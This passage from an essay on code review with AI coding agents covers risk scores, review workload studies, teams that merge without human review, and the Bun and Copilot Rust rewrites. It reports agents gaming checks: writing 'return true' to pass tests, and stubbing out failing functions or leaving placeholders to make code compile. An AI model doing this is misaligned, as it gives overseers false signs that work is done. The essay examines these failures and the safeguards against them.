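The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff "by over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean that diffs closed 3.3 times as fast, which is a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. The other reported figure, a 35% reduction in the median time that diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review, can be taken as stated. Both figures compare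 RADAR's diffs with human-reviewed ones, which are probably harder on average.

### How much a risk score can catch

Adams and colleagues explain the risk score with an example in which it flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company has 1,000 diffs, five of which would cause incidents. The score flags 100 diffs, including three of those five, and the other two are among the 900 that nobody has to read.

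| Which diffs people read | Reviews | Harmful diffs they see | Reviews per harmful diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 100 | 0.5 on average | 200 |
| The 100 with the highest risk scores | 100 | 3 | 33 |
| All of them | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |

If a team has time for 100 careful reviews, using the score to choose which diffs to review finds six times as many harmful ones as choosing at random. Finding the last two harmful diffs would take another 900 reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage those two could do. It probably isn't if the worst outcome is a page that breaks for ten minutes. If one of them could expose every customer's orders, a fixed rule should have sent it to a person whatever its score.

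The table counts the harmful diffs that reviewers see, but reviewers won't recognize all of them as harmful. If they recognize two of the three flagged ones, three of the five harmful diffs get through. Having people read all 1,000 diffs won't necessarily catch more, because they may read each one less carefully.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged diffs is a weak way to monitor the score. If two of 900 unflagged diffs are harmful and a team reads 90, the chance that it reads at least one of the harmful ones is only about 19%. A team learns more by tracing every incident back to the diff that caused it and recording whether the score had flagged that diff. A small organization won't have enough incidents to train a risk model, but it can use written rules about files and kinds of change instead.

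### Predicting how much work a review will take

Review effort is easier to predict than harm, because harmful changes are rare while every review leaves a record. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 pull requests that coding agents submitted to 2,807 public projects. The model uses only information available at submission, such as the number of changed lines, the types of file and whether the description includes a plan. They counted a pull request as high-effort if it was in the top 20% by number of reviews and comments.

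A team that looked only at the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would find 69% of the high-effort ones. On later pull requests, the model had an AUC of 0.96, meaning it ranked a high-effort pull request above one that wasn't 96% of the time. But size alone scored 0.93. On projects not in its training data, the model scored 0.83 and size alone 0.65, so a new team can expect weaker predictions. A model that used only the descriptions scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

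Dao and colleagues suggest flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that arrive without a plan. This is a sensible way to protect reviewers' time, because the pull request's author can split or explain the work before anyone opens the diff.

Using the same prediction to decide which changes can safely skip review would be a mistake. The shop's download code is only about 20 lines, so a model that depends heavily on size would probably predict an easy review. 28.3% of the pull requests were merged almost immediately and, as with silent approvals, the data doesn't show whether anyone had read them.

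### Which changes reviewers accept without explanation

Reviewers already sort changes by kind. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 practitioners how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if CI had passed. The table shows how many answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
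| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The kind of change mattered more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Few reviewers would accept security code from anyone without an explanation, but most would accept a cleanup from an AI without one. The effect of AI authorship may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation.

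Refactoring had the largest gap between human and AI authors, yet RADAR treats it as safe. The reviewers have a point, because somebody has to check that a refactoring doesn't change behaviour, and CI checks this only where tests exist. RADAR's reviewer agent reads the code to decide whether the behaviour stays the same. A team with fewer tests than Meta should be more cautious about letting refactoring through.

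Before they start reading an AI-written pull request, 66.5% of reviewers require it to pass CI or tests, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. A vague, generic description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%. Only 19.2% apply the same criteria for starting a review whoever the author is.

### Merging without human review

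Some teams have stopped requiring human review altogether. An AI team at StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, doesn't allow people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that ordinary tests weren't enough to replace review, because agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true` to pass them. The team therefore writes *scenarios* that describe how users should be able to use the software, and often stores them outside the code so that the coding agent can't adjust its work to fit them.

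StrongDM also built imitations of outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

This is much stronger testing than most teams have. But a high average can hide a serious fault. If one run in 1,000 gives a customer's records to a stranger and the rest go well, satisfaction is 99.9%. McCarthy doesn't report how many defects have reached users, so it is hard to judge how well the method replaces review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this way of working inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does,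 and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

OpenAI's example fits the criteria for low-risk changes more easily. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team built an internal product from an empty project, with Codex writing every line of code. In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached about a million lines. Human review of pull requests is optional, and few checks can block a merge. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a later account, the team now does no human code review.

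Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces code more slowly. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so most mistakes affected colleagues who could report them. The team had also put a lot of work into automatic checks. Its agents can start the program, use it in a browser and read its logs, and linters enforce rules about which parts of the code may depend on each other.

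Even so, code quality declined when nobody maintained it. Agents copied weak patterns that were already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Agents now look for such patterns and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the structure of the code will stay coherent over several years.

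It is hard to say how often code is merged without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organization or had at least 10 stars. It found that 44.3% had no human reviewer, while *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* put the share at about 14% for early 2026. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. Amplifying doesn't count reviews by the pull request's own author, which leaves out the many developers who run an agent under their own account and check its work themselves.

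### Requiring a person for every change

OWASP, by contrast, says that a developer should explicitly approve all AI-generated code before it merges, and that approval by an AI reviewer is no substitute. It also says that every change should have a human owner responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance.

*付録 C*, a Japanese edition of an appendix on secure coding with AI, has a narrower rule that an agent must not be able to approve, merge, sign or deploy anything it generated. On its own, this rule would still let one agent approve another's work.

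Open-source projects have written their own rules for AI-assisted contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 51% require contributors to disclose them, and 74% require human involvement. Human involvement can mean that contributors must check their own work, which is a weaker requirement than review by someone else. A few projects refuse AI-generated code entirely because of concerns about its origin, quality, or who is accountable for it.

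A strict rule makes particular sense for a public project. Its maintainers often know nothing about the person who sent a change or the agent that wrote it, whereas a company can look up how a runbook has performed over the past 60 days. The maintainers may also have to support the code for years after the contributor has left.

Mandatory review is also simple to enforce, and it can't misclassify a dangerous change. But a system that requires approval can't easily make anyone read carefully. A team can keep most of the benefit by giving every change a named owner and asking for careful reading only where the criteria call for it. The owner of a runbook would then be responsible for all of its diffs and for stopping the runbook when something goes wrong.

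### What Amazon changed after its outages

Amazon has made a change that applies to important systems in general, not specifically to AI-written code. This change is better documented than the one in early 2026 press reports, which suggested that Amazon had brought back senior sign-off because AI-written code was causing outages. Amazon disputes most of that account.

The first report concerned an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused two interruptions in an AWS service. Amazon replied that there had been only one, affecting one service in one region, and blamed "misconfigured access controls", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers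 access by agents.

In March, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that any such requirement exists, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

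Internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a document for the meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the phrase was removed before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on those systems must document their changes and have two people review them.

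Both accounts could be accurate, because Amazon denies adding approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, while the reported reset covers critical systems regardless of who or what wrote the code. In NDTV's account, the worst outage had little to do with AI. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March after someone deployed a change without formal documentation and approval. Requiring senior engineers to read AI-written code wouldn't have helped much if people could bypass the approval process.

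Sorting by system also spares a team from having to work out how much of each diff a model wrote. The shop can do this with GitHub's `CODEOWNERS` file, which OWASP recommends for sensitive files:

```text
/exports/     @shop/senior
/payments/    @shop/senior
/.github/     @shop/senior
/AGENTS.md    @shop/senior
```

If the shop also turns on the setting that requires these approvals, GitHub won't merge a change to any of these files until a senior engineer approves it. The third line protects the CI configuration and, if the shop keeps it in that folder, the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. The executor's change to `list_orders` wouldn't need a senior engineer's approval, because that function is in `orders/queries.py`, which isn't on the list. That is probably acceptable, since the mistake would show customers their own cancelled orders and is easy to undo.

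## Three projects followed from plan to merge

A team that merges code without reading all of it needs another way to catch faults. In three projects from 2026, people left most or much of the code unread. One project added a small feature to a personal assistant. The other two converted large programs to Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors.

### Email for a personal assistant

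Stavros Korokithakis's workflow started the Hacker News argument about separate models. *I don't care for the joy of programming* (Korokithakis, 2026) includes an annotated session in which he added email to Stavrobot, an assistant that already handled Telegram, WhatsApp and Signal. He talks only to the planner, Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 executes the plan. OpenAI's Codex always reviews the result, and he sometimes adds Google's Gemini, or Opus for important projects. When the reviewers disagree, the planner decides.

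The session began with a two-sentence request. The planner read the code and asked questions under five headings, including how email would arrive and whether the bot should keep track of threads. Korokithakis answered them and asked for possible edge cases. One was that the web address for incoming mail had to be public, so anyone could send fake messages to it unless the bot checked for a shared secret.

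He also caught a problem the planner had missed with Stavrobot's list of people who may write to it. The settings page checked that each entry was a phone number, so he told the planner not to apply that check to email addresses.

The final plan had six tasks and a list of things not to build, such as threading and read receipts. Korokithakis had told the planner to start only when he said "approved". When he answered its last two questions without using that word, it asked for approval again.

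After the agents finished, all 421 tests passed and the type checker found no errors. Korokithakis then sent the bot an email, and the bot dropped it. The function that registers the owner's accounts covered the three older services but not email, so the bot didn't recognize its owner. The plan he had approved didn't include this function, so comparing the diff with the plan wouldn't have revealed the fault. The new tests checked separate parts of the feature, such as the shared secret and the list of permitted senders, but apparently not the whole path of a message from the owner.

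Korokithakis noticed from the agent's explanation that the code handled each service separately when it could have used one shared list. The agent replaced four blocks with a loop, so adding another service is less likely to cause the same fault.

After further use, Korokithakis found a case that nobody had considered. He gives each company a different address at his own domain, and the bot ignored mail he forwarded from those addresses. He wanted the bot to treat every address at the domain as his. The planner advised against this until he explained why he wanted it. He then warned that an address such as `"me@mydomain.com"@evildomain.com` must not match, an attack that the agent hadn't raised.

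The feature took about an hour. Korokithakis says that he has never read most of the code in the projects he builds this way, but that he knows every choice made above the level of individual functions. He later said, commenting as stavros, that he pushes the output to production unless a change is very large.

Some readers criticized Korokithakis's code. One found a function of almost 200 lines with no visible structure in Stavrobot, then partly withdrew the complaint after seeing that most of the function was validation and error handling and that the main work happened elsewhere. Another found a 1,000-line file in one of his other projects. Both complaints are about maintainability, and neither reader reported wrong results. Korokithakis had run the assistant for close to a month and called it extremely reliable. But he also says his projects still turn into a mess when he doesn't know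 the technology, because he fails to catch the model's bad decisions.

### Bun's million-line merge

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to convert 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also promotes his employer's product.

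Sumner's main design decisions were to convert everything at once and to keep the Rust close to the Zig, leaving improvements for later. He avoided a gradual conversion because it needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. The close translation kept the code familiar to the team and gave reviewers an original to compare with each translated file.

For the plan, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second file. Reviewer agents checked both documents, and he read over them. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

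In the full run, one agent translated each file and two others, in separate contexts, looked for reasons it wouldn't work. A fourth applied the fixes. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. The agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start, and then work through the failing tests. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

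Some agents ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked agents to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and some wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He usually corrected the instructions instead of the code. For example, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before merging, he also checked that CI was running the tests and not skipping them.

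The final pull request added 1,009,257 lines, according to *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026). Sumner says he checked that the reviewer agents were catching discrepancies and compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig himself, but he doesn't say how much. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest rate Cohen recommended for careful review, a person could read 44,000 lines in eleven eight-hour days, or about 4% of the diff. Reading 24 hours a day would raise that to 13%. Comparing a translation with its original may be faster, but Sumner can't have read most of the diff carefully. Following along as the agents worked would also have been difficult, because early commits contained 12 to 90 files each, according to *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*.

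Bun's existing test suite was the main substitute for reading the code. The tests are in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could check the Rust version without changes. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that every test passed on all platforms before the merge, with none skipped or deleted. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* puts the pass rate at 99.8%, which may describe an earlier stage.

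The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

### What Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

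```text
Zig:   assert(add_file(graph) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(graph) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file and check the result, but the compiler removes the whole Rust line from release builds, the ones users get. In those builds the file was never added, and pages in some React projects stopped updating properly during development. The fault didn't appear in debug builds, which programmers use while working on the Rust code. A reviewer comparing the two versions could easily miss it, so the most reliable check would be to run the same tests on a release build.

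Another fault came from a size limit that an agent had set to 64, noting in a comment that this was a stand-in until a later phase. The low limit cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more than that. A simple linter that rejected words such as "stand-in" and "placeholder" would probably have caught the fault before the merge.

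Critics were more concerned about memory safety. Rust programmers use the keyword `unsafe` to mark code where the compiler can't guarantee it, and *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* reports 13,365 such blocks. Sumner says that they contain about 4% of the code and that most are single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries. The day after the merge, someone opened an issue complaining that the code failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory use in Rust. Passing tests can't rule out this kind of fault, because a program can misuse memory and still return the right answer.

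The team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code. It has also addressed the findings of 11 rounds of AI security review, and it continuously feeds generated input to Bun's parsers to look for crashes. By July, this last check had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 GB to 0.6 GB.

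Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release. Use on this scale is good evidence that the main functions work, but Claude Code doesn't use everything in Bun. In July, other users could get the Rust version only as a preview, so 19 regressions is an early count.

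### Copilot's runtime, replaced piece by piece

Rewriting a working program has long had a bad reputation. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites him and lists several companies that have recently done such rewrites, including GitHub.

GitHub converted the Copilot runtime, the program that manages Copilot's agent sessions, tools and calls to models, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub led the work, and coding agents wrote most of the code in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026) argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

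Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced the program in pieces. According to Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, the new code arrived in 128 pull requests, and the existing end-to-end tests, which use the whole program much as a customer would, ran against it throughout. For one large part, Toub ran 15 agent sessions on separate branches. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that releases continued during the conversion, with an interface connecting the Rust code to the remaining JavaScript.

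This approach requires the temporary code that Sumner wanted to avoid. But it makes faults easier to trace, because a fault that appears just after a merge is probably in the piece that just changed. The team can then revert that piece and keep the rest.

Even so, the pull requests were too large to read carefully. If those 128 pull requests contained all 800,000 lines, each added 6,250 lines of Rust on average. At 500 lines an hour, an average one would take more than 12 hours to read and all of them would take 1,600 hours, which is nearly three people reading full time for the whole project. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) writes that no human read all the Rust, although Toub's teammates did review the work. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense.

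The tokens cost about $120,000, and Toub estimates that the work would once have taken a team a year or two. As with Bun, the token cost excludes the engineers' wages. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times as fast when it runs as a separate program, and six to 21 times as fast when it runs inside the program that uses it, which users have to turn on. Downie doesn't mention any regressions, but his post is a short summary and can't be compared with Sumner's list.

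### Checking new code against the old program

| | Stavrobot's email | Bun | Copilot's runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled the design | Korokithakis, in conversation with Opus | Sumner | GitHub's engineers, led by Toub |
| Plan | Six tasks | Two guides and a three-file trial | Replace one piece at a time |
| Models | Opus planned, Sonnet wrote, Codex and sometimes others reviewed | Claude agents wrote and reviewed | Copilot's agents wrote most of the code |
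| Main checks | 421 tests, then using the feature | Existing test suite | Existing end-to-end tests |
| What people read | The plan, but little of the code | The guides, agents' output and some of the code | Some of the code |
| Known faults after the checks passed | The bot dropped its owner's email | 19 regressions by July | None mentioned by Downie |
| Time | About an hour | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
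| Tokens | No figure | $165,000 | $120,000 |

The two rewrites were far larger than the email feature but in one respect easier to check, because the old program already showed what the new code should do in most cases. *What's in a codebase?* describes existing code as the most faithful specification of a product, since it is what people use. *The great software rewrite* points out that an agent converting that code doesn't have to invent the product. The agent can also compare each new piece with the old one. The existing tests were written before the agents started work, so if an agent misreads the old code, those tests won't contain the same mistake. The shop's executor, by contrast, wrote both the refund total and its test, and made the same mistake in both.

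A team with few tests can instead run the old and new versions of its code on the same input and compare the results. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used this method to convert part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. The two versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developer directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks.

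If the online shop rewrote its shipping code, it could check the new version with last year's orders:

```python
for order in last_years_orders:
    assert new_fee(order) == old_fee(order)
```

Nobody has to work out the correct fee for each order, and any failure is an order that the two versions treat differently. But if the old code still charges for shipping on orders of exactly 50 euros, the new code will pass by making the same mistake. Bun's agents copied an error of this kind from the Zig code, and it began to cause crashes when the smaller limit on file names made it reachable. A comparison also covers only the inputs that somebody tries, so the shop would learn nothing about orders over 10,000 euros if it had none last year.

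The low rate of known faults in Bun is therefore weak evidence that a new feature needs little reading. Korokithakis could not have consulted an earlier version of Stavrobot to settle whether every address at his domain should count as his. He only noticed the question when he forwarded an email and the bot ignored it.

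## How much human review limits output

Most changes have no older program to check them against, so teams still ask people to review them, and people can read only a limited amount of code. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, half of respondents said developers open at least 25% more pull requests than before they had AI tools, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The survey collected opinions, but three studies from 2026 used records of developers' work.

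### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have used AI without any record of it. Since people often try new tools when they are busy, the comparison developer also needed to have opened a pull request on the matching date. They ran the same comparison on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

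The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These figures average each developer's percentage change, so a developer with one commit a week counts as much as one with 100. If the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Less active developers gained the most, so the adopters' total output probably grew by less than the percentages in the table.

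Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, which is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. The largest drop is between lines and files, before any review, and may occur because agents write longer code. A team that releases monthly may also keep to its schedule and put more into each release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, objects that software development isn't a conveyor belt, since one commit can change fifty files, but still finds the model useful for showing where human gatekeeping slows things down.

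### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

In the model Demirer and colleagues fitted to these results, each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people's time.

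A simplified version with equal weights is

**Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)**

where *A* is AI output, *H* is human effort and *Y* is the result. All three start at 1, and the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI output rises tenfold and human effort stays the same, A⁻³ falls to 0.001. The bracket comes to 0.5005, and *Y* is 1.26. Ten times as much AI output therefore raises the result by only 26%.

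| AI output | Human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Most of the gain comes from the first doubling of AI output. After that, the result depends almost entirely on human effort. The equal weights are only illustrative, and the size of the gain depends heavily on them. With a weight of 0.8 on AI output, the same tenfold increase would raise the result by 71%.

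The estimate of 0.25 applies to every stage, from combining lines into files to publishing a release, so it doesn't measure code review in particular. The calculation also keeps human effort fixed, but people who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

### One company with a target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines code review at one medium-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a control for general trends.

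The company reached its target in the tenth month. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use at its April 2026 level raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact figure is uncertain. The company put no limit on AI spending, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

Developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers got more changes and longer ones. By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Applied to every 100 pull requests at the start, the study's percentages give roughly these numbers:

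| What happened to the pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer, while the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

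### Hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. They compared firms that adopted coding agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison is valid only if the firms would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on how long security checks and legal approval took, which has little to do with a firm's growth.

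The August version of Chen and Stratton's study covered 718 firms up to March 2026. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but they found no significant rise in resolved issues, tasks that a team marks as finished once the code is live. They could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

The November version covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study. Its data run to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these results:

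| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Coding labour | −22.7% |
| Review labour | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

In the August version, the estimate for resolved issues is now above the 12% limit. Agents may have improved between March and August, or firms may have learned to use them better, but the sample of firms also changed.

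Review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each one took about 6% more labour, but active review lasted 58.5% longer. Much of that extra time was probably spent waiting, for example for the author to revise the code.

### Why queues lengthen suddenly

A moderate increase in work can cause a much larger increase in waiting. In the simplest queue, changes arrive at random times, the time needed for each review varies randomly, and one reviewer takes them in order. The average wait before a review starts is

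**average review time × u / (1 − u)**

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. Suppose a reviewer at the shop needs 24 minutes for an average change, so 20 changes would fill an eight-hour day:

| Changes per day | Load (*u*) | *u* / (1 − *u*) | Average wait in working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 3.6 |
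| 19 | 95% | 19 | 7.6 |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | – | Keeps growing |

If a reviewer can handle 20 changes a day, going from 16 changes a day to 19 makes the wait almost five times as long. At 16, or 80% of capacity, the reviewer has enough spare time to catch up after a busy morning. At 19, or 95%, the backlog often lasts until the next busy morning adds to it.

Real queues are less regular than this. An agent that submits ten changes at once makes the wait longer, and a reviewer who takes short changes first makes the average wait shorter. Two reviewers who share a queue of 38 changes a day are each as busy as one reviewer with 19, but the average wait falls from 7.6 hours to 3.7 because whoever is free takes the next change.

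Sharing review work is effective only if both people know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A firm can hire a second reviewer in a few weeks, but that person may need much longer to learn how the shop's orders, refunds and permissions work together.

The same formula shows why reviewers are tempted to hurry. If the reviewer with 19 changes a day spends 20 minutes on each instead of 24, the load falls to 79% and the average wait to about 1.3 hours. Everybody notices the shorter wait immediately, but a fault missed because of the shorter review may not appear for months.

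### Whether review became more careful

The two workplace studies seem to disagree about how reviewers responded. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half at the company with the target, while comments per change rose across Chen and Stratton's firms. Woodruff had written that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's paper.

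The average number of comments per change can rise even as fewer changes get any comments. Suppose four changes out of ten get five comments each, an average of two per change. If later only two out of ten get comments, but those two get 14 each, the average rises to 2.8. Something like this seems to have happened at the company. Its AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

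The amount of extra work also differed greatly. Chen and Stratton's firms had 36% more pull requests, which they could largely handle by moving people's time from coding to review. The company had more than three times as many as before. It also measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reviewers could raise by approving quickly. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

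People reviewed more in total in both studies. Even at the company, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds. Two studies aren't proof, but they fit a pattern in which reviewers put in more effort while they can keep up and let more changes through once they can't. The pressure and fatigue that Microsoft reviewers reported also fit this pattern.

Overall waiting times can hide that change. At the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point, before delays shortened in early 2026. But for pull requests with human comments, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the rise in volume. A manager who watched only the overall figure would think reviewers had become faster, when it actually improved because fewer changes went through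 careful review.

### What reverts and bug reports miss

Neither study found a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring because reverts or bug reports should have risen sharply if reviewers had let through many obvious faults. Smaller or slower damage would be harder to detect.

The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests does not. At the company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share fell. Users are affected by the number of faulty changes, even if their share falls. Bug fixes per developer rose even faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level, while new features rose to 2.1 times. Some of those fixes may have repaired old faults, which agents make easier to fix.

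Another problem is that many of the AI-written changes were recent, so their faults had little time to appear. AI wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests by the end of the study, but only a small share at the start.

Both measures would miss the problems in the shop's download link. Nobody would revert the code or file a report until someone noticed the missing owner check, and the duplicated expiry check might never lead to either.

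Bug reports may also miss small faults that a developer with an agent fixes immediately without reporting, and a report about a misplaced button counts as much as one about leaked records. Woodruff notes that Chen and Stratton's paper has no data on production incidents. A result of "no significant change" could also mean there was a moderate increase that the study couldn't distinguish from chance.

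### A delay to remove or a safeguard at work

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that software teams no longer need human code review. He says that agents can serve every stated purpose of review more cheaply, and that requiring people to approve everything agents write gives no meaningful assurance and can't keep pace with their output.

The company's experience partly supports him. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the revert rate stayed low. In April 2026, nearly half of the pull requests were only approved without comment by a person, which may not have provided much assurance. But the company may have skipped human review mainly for safe changes, and the revert rate would not have reflected many of the faults that matter most.

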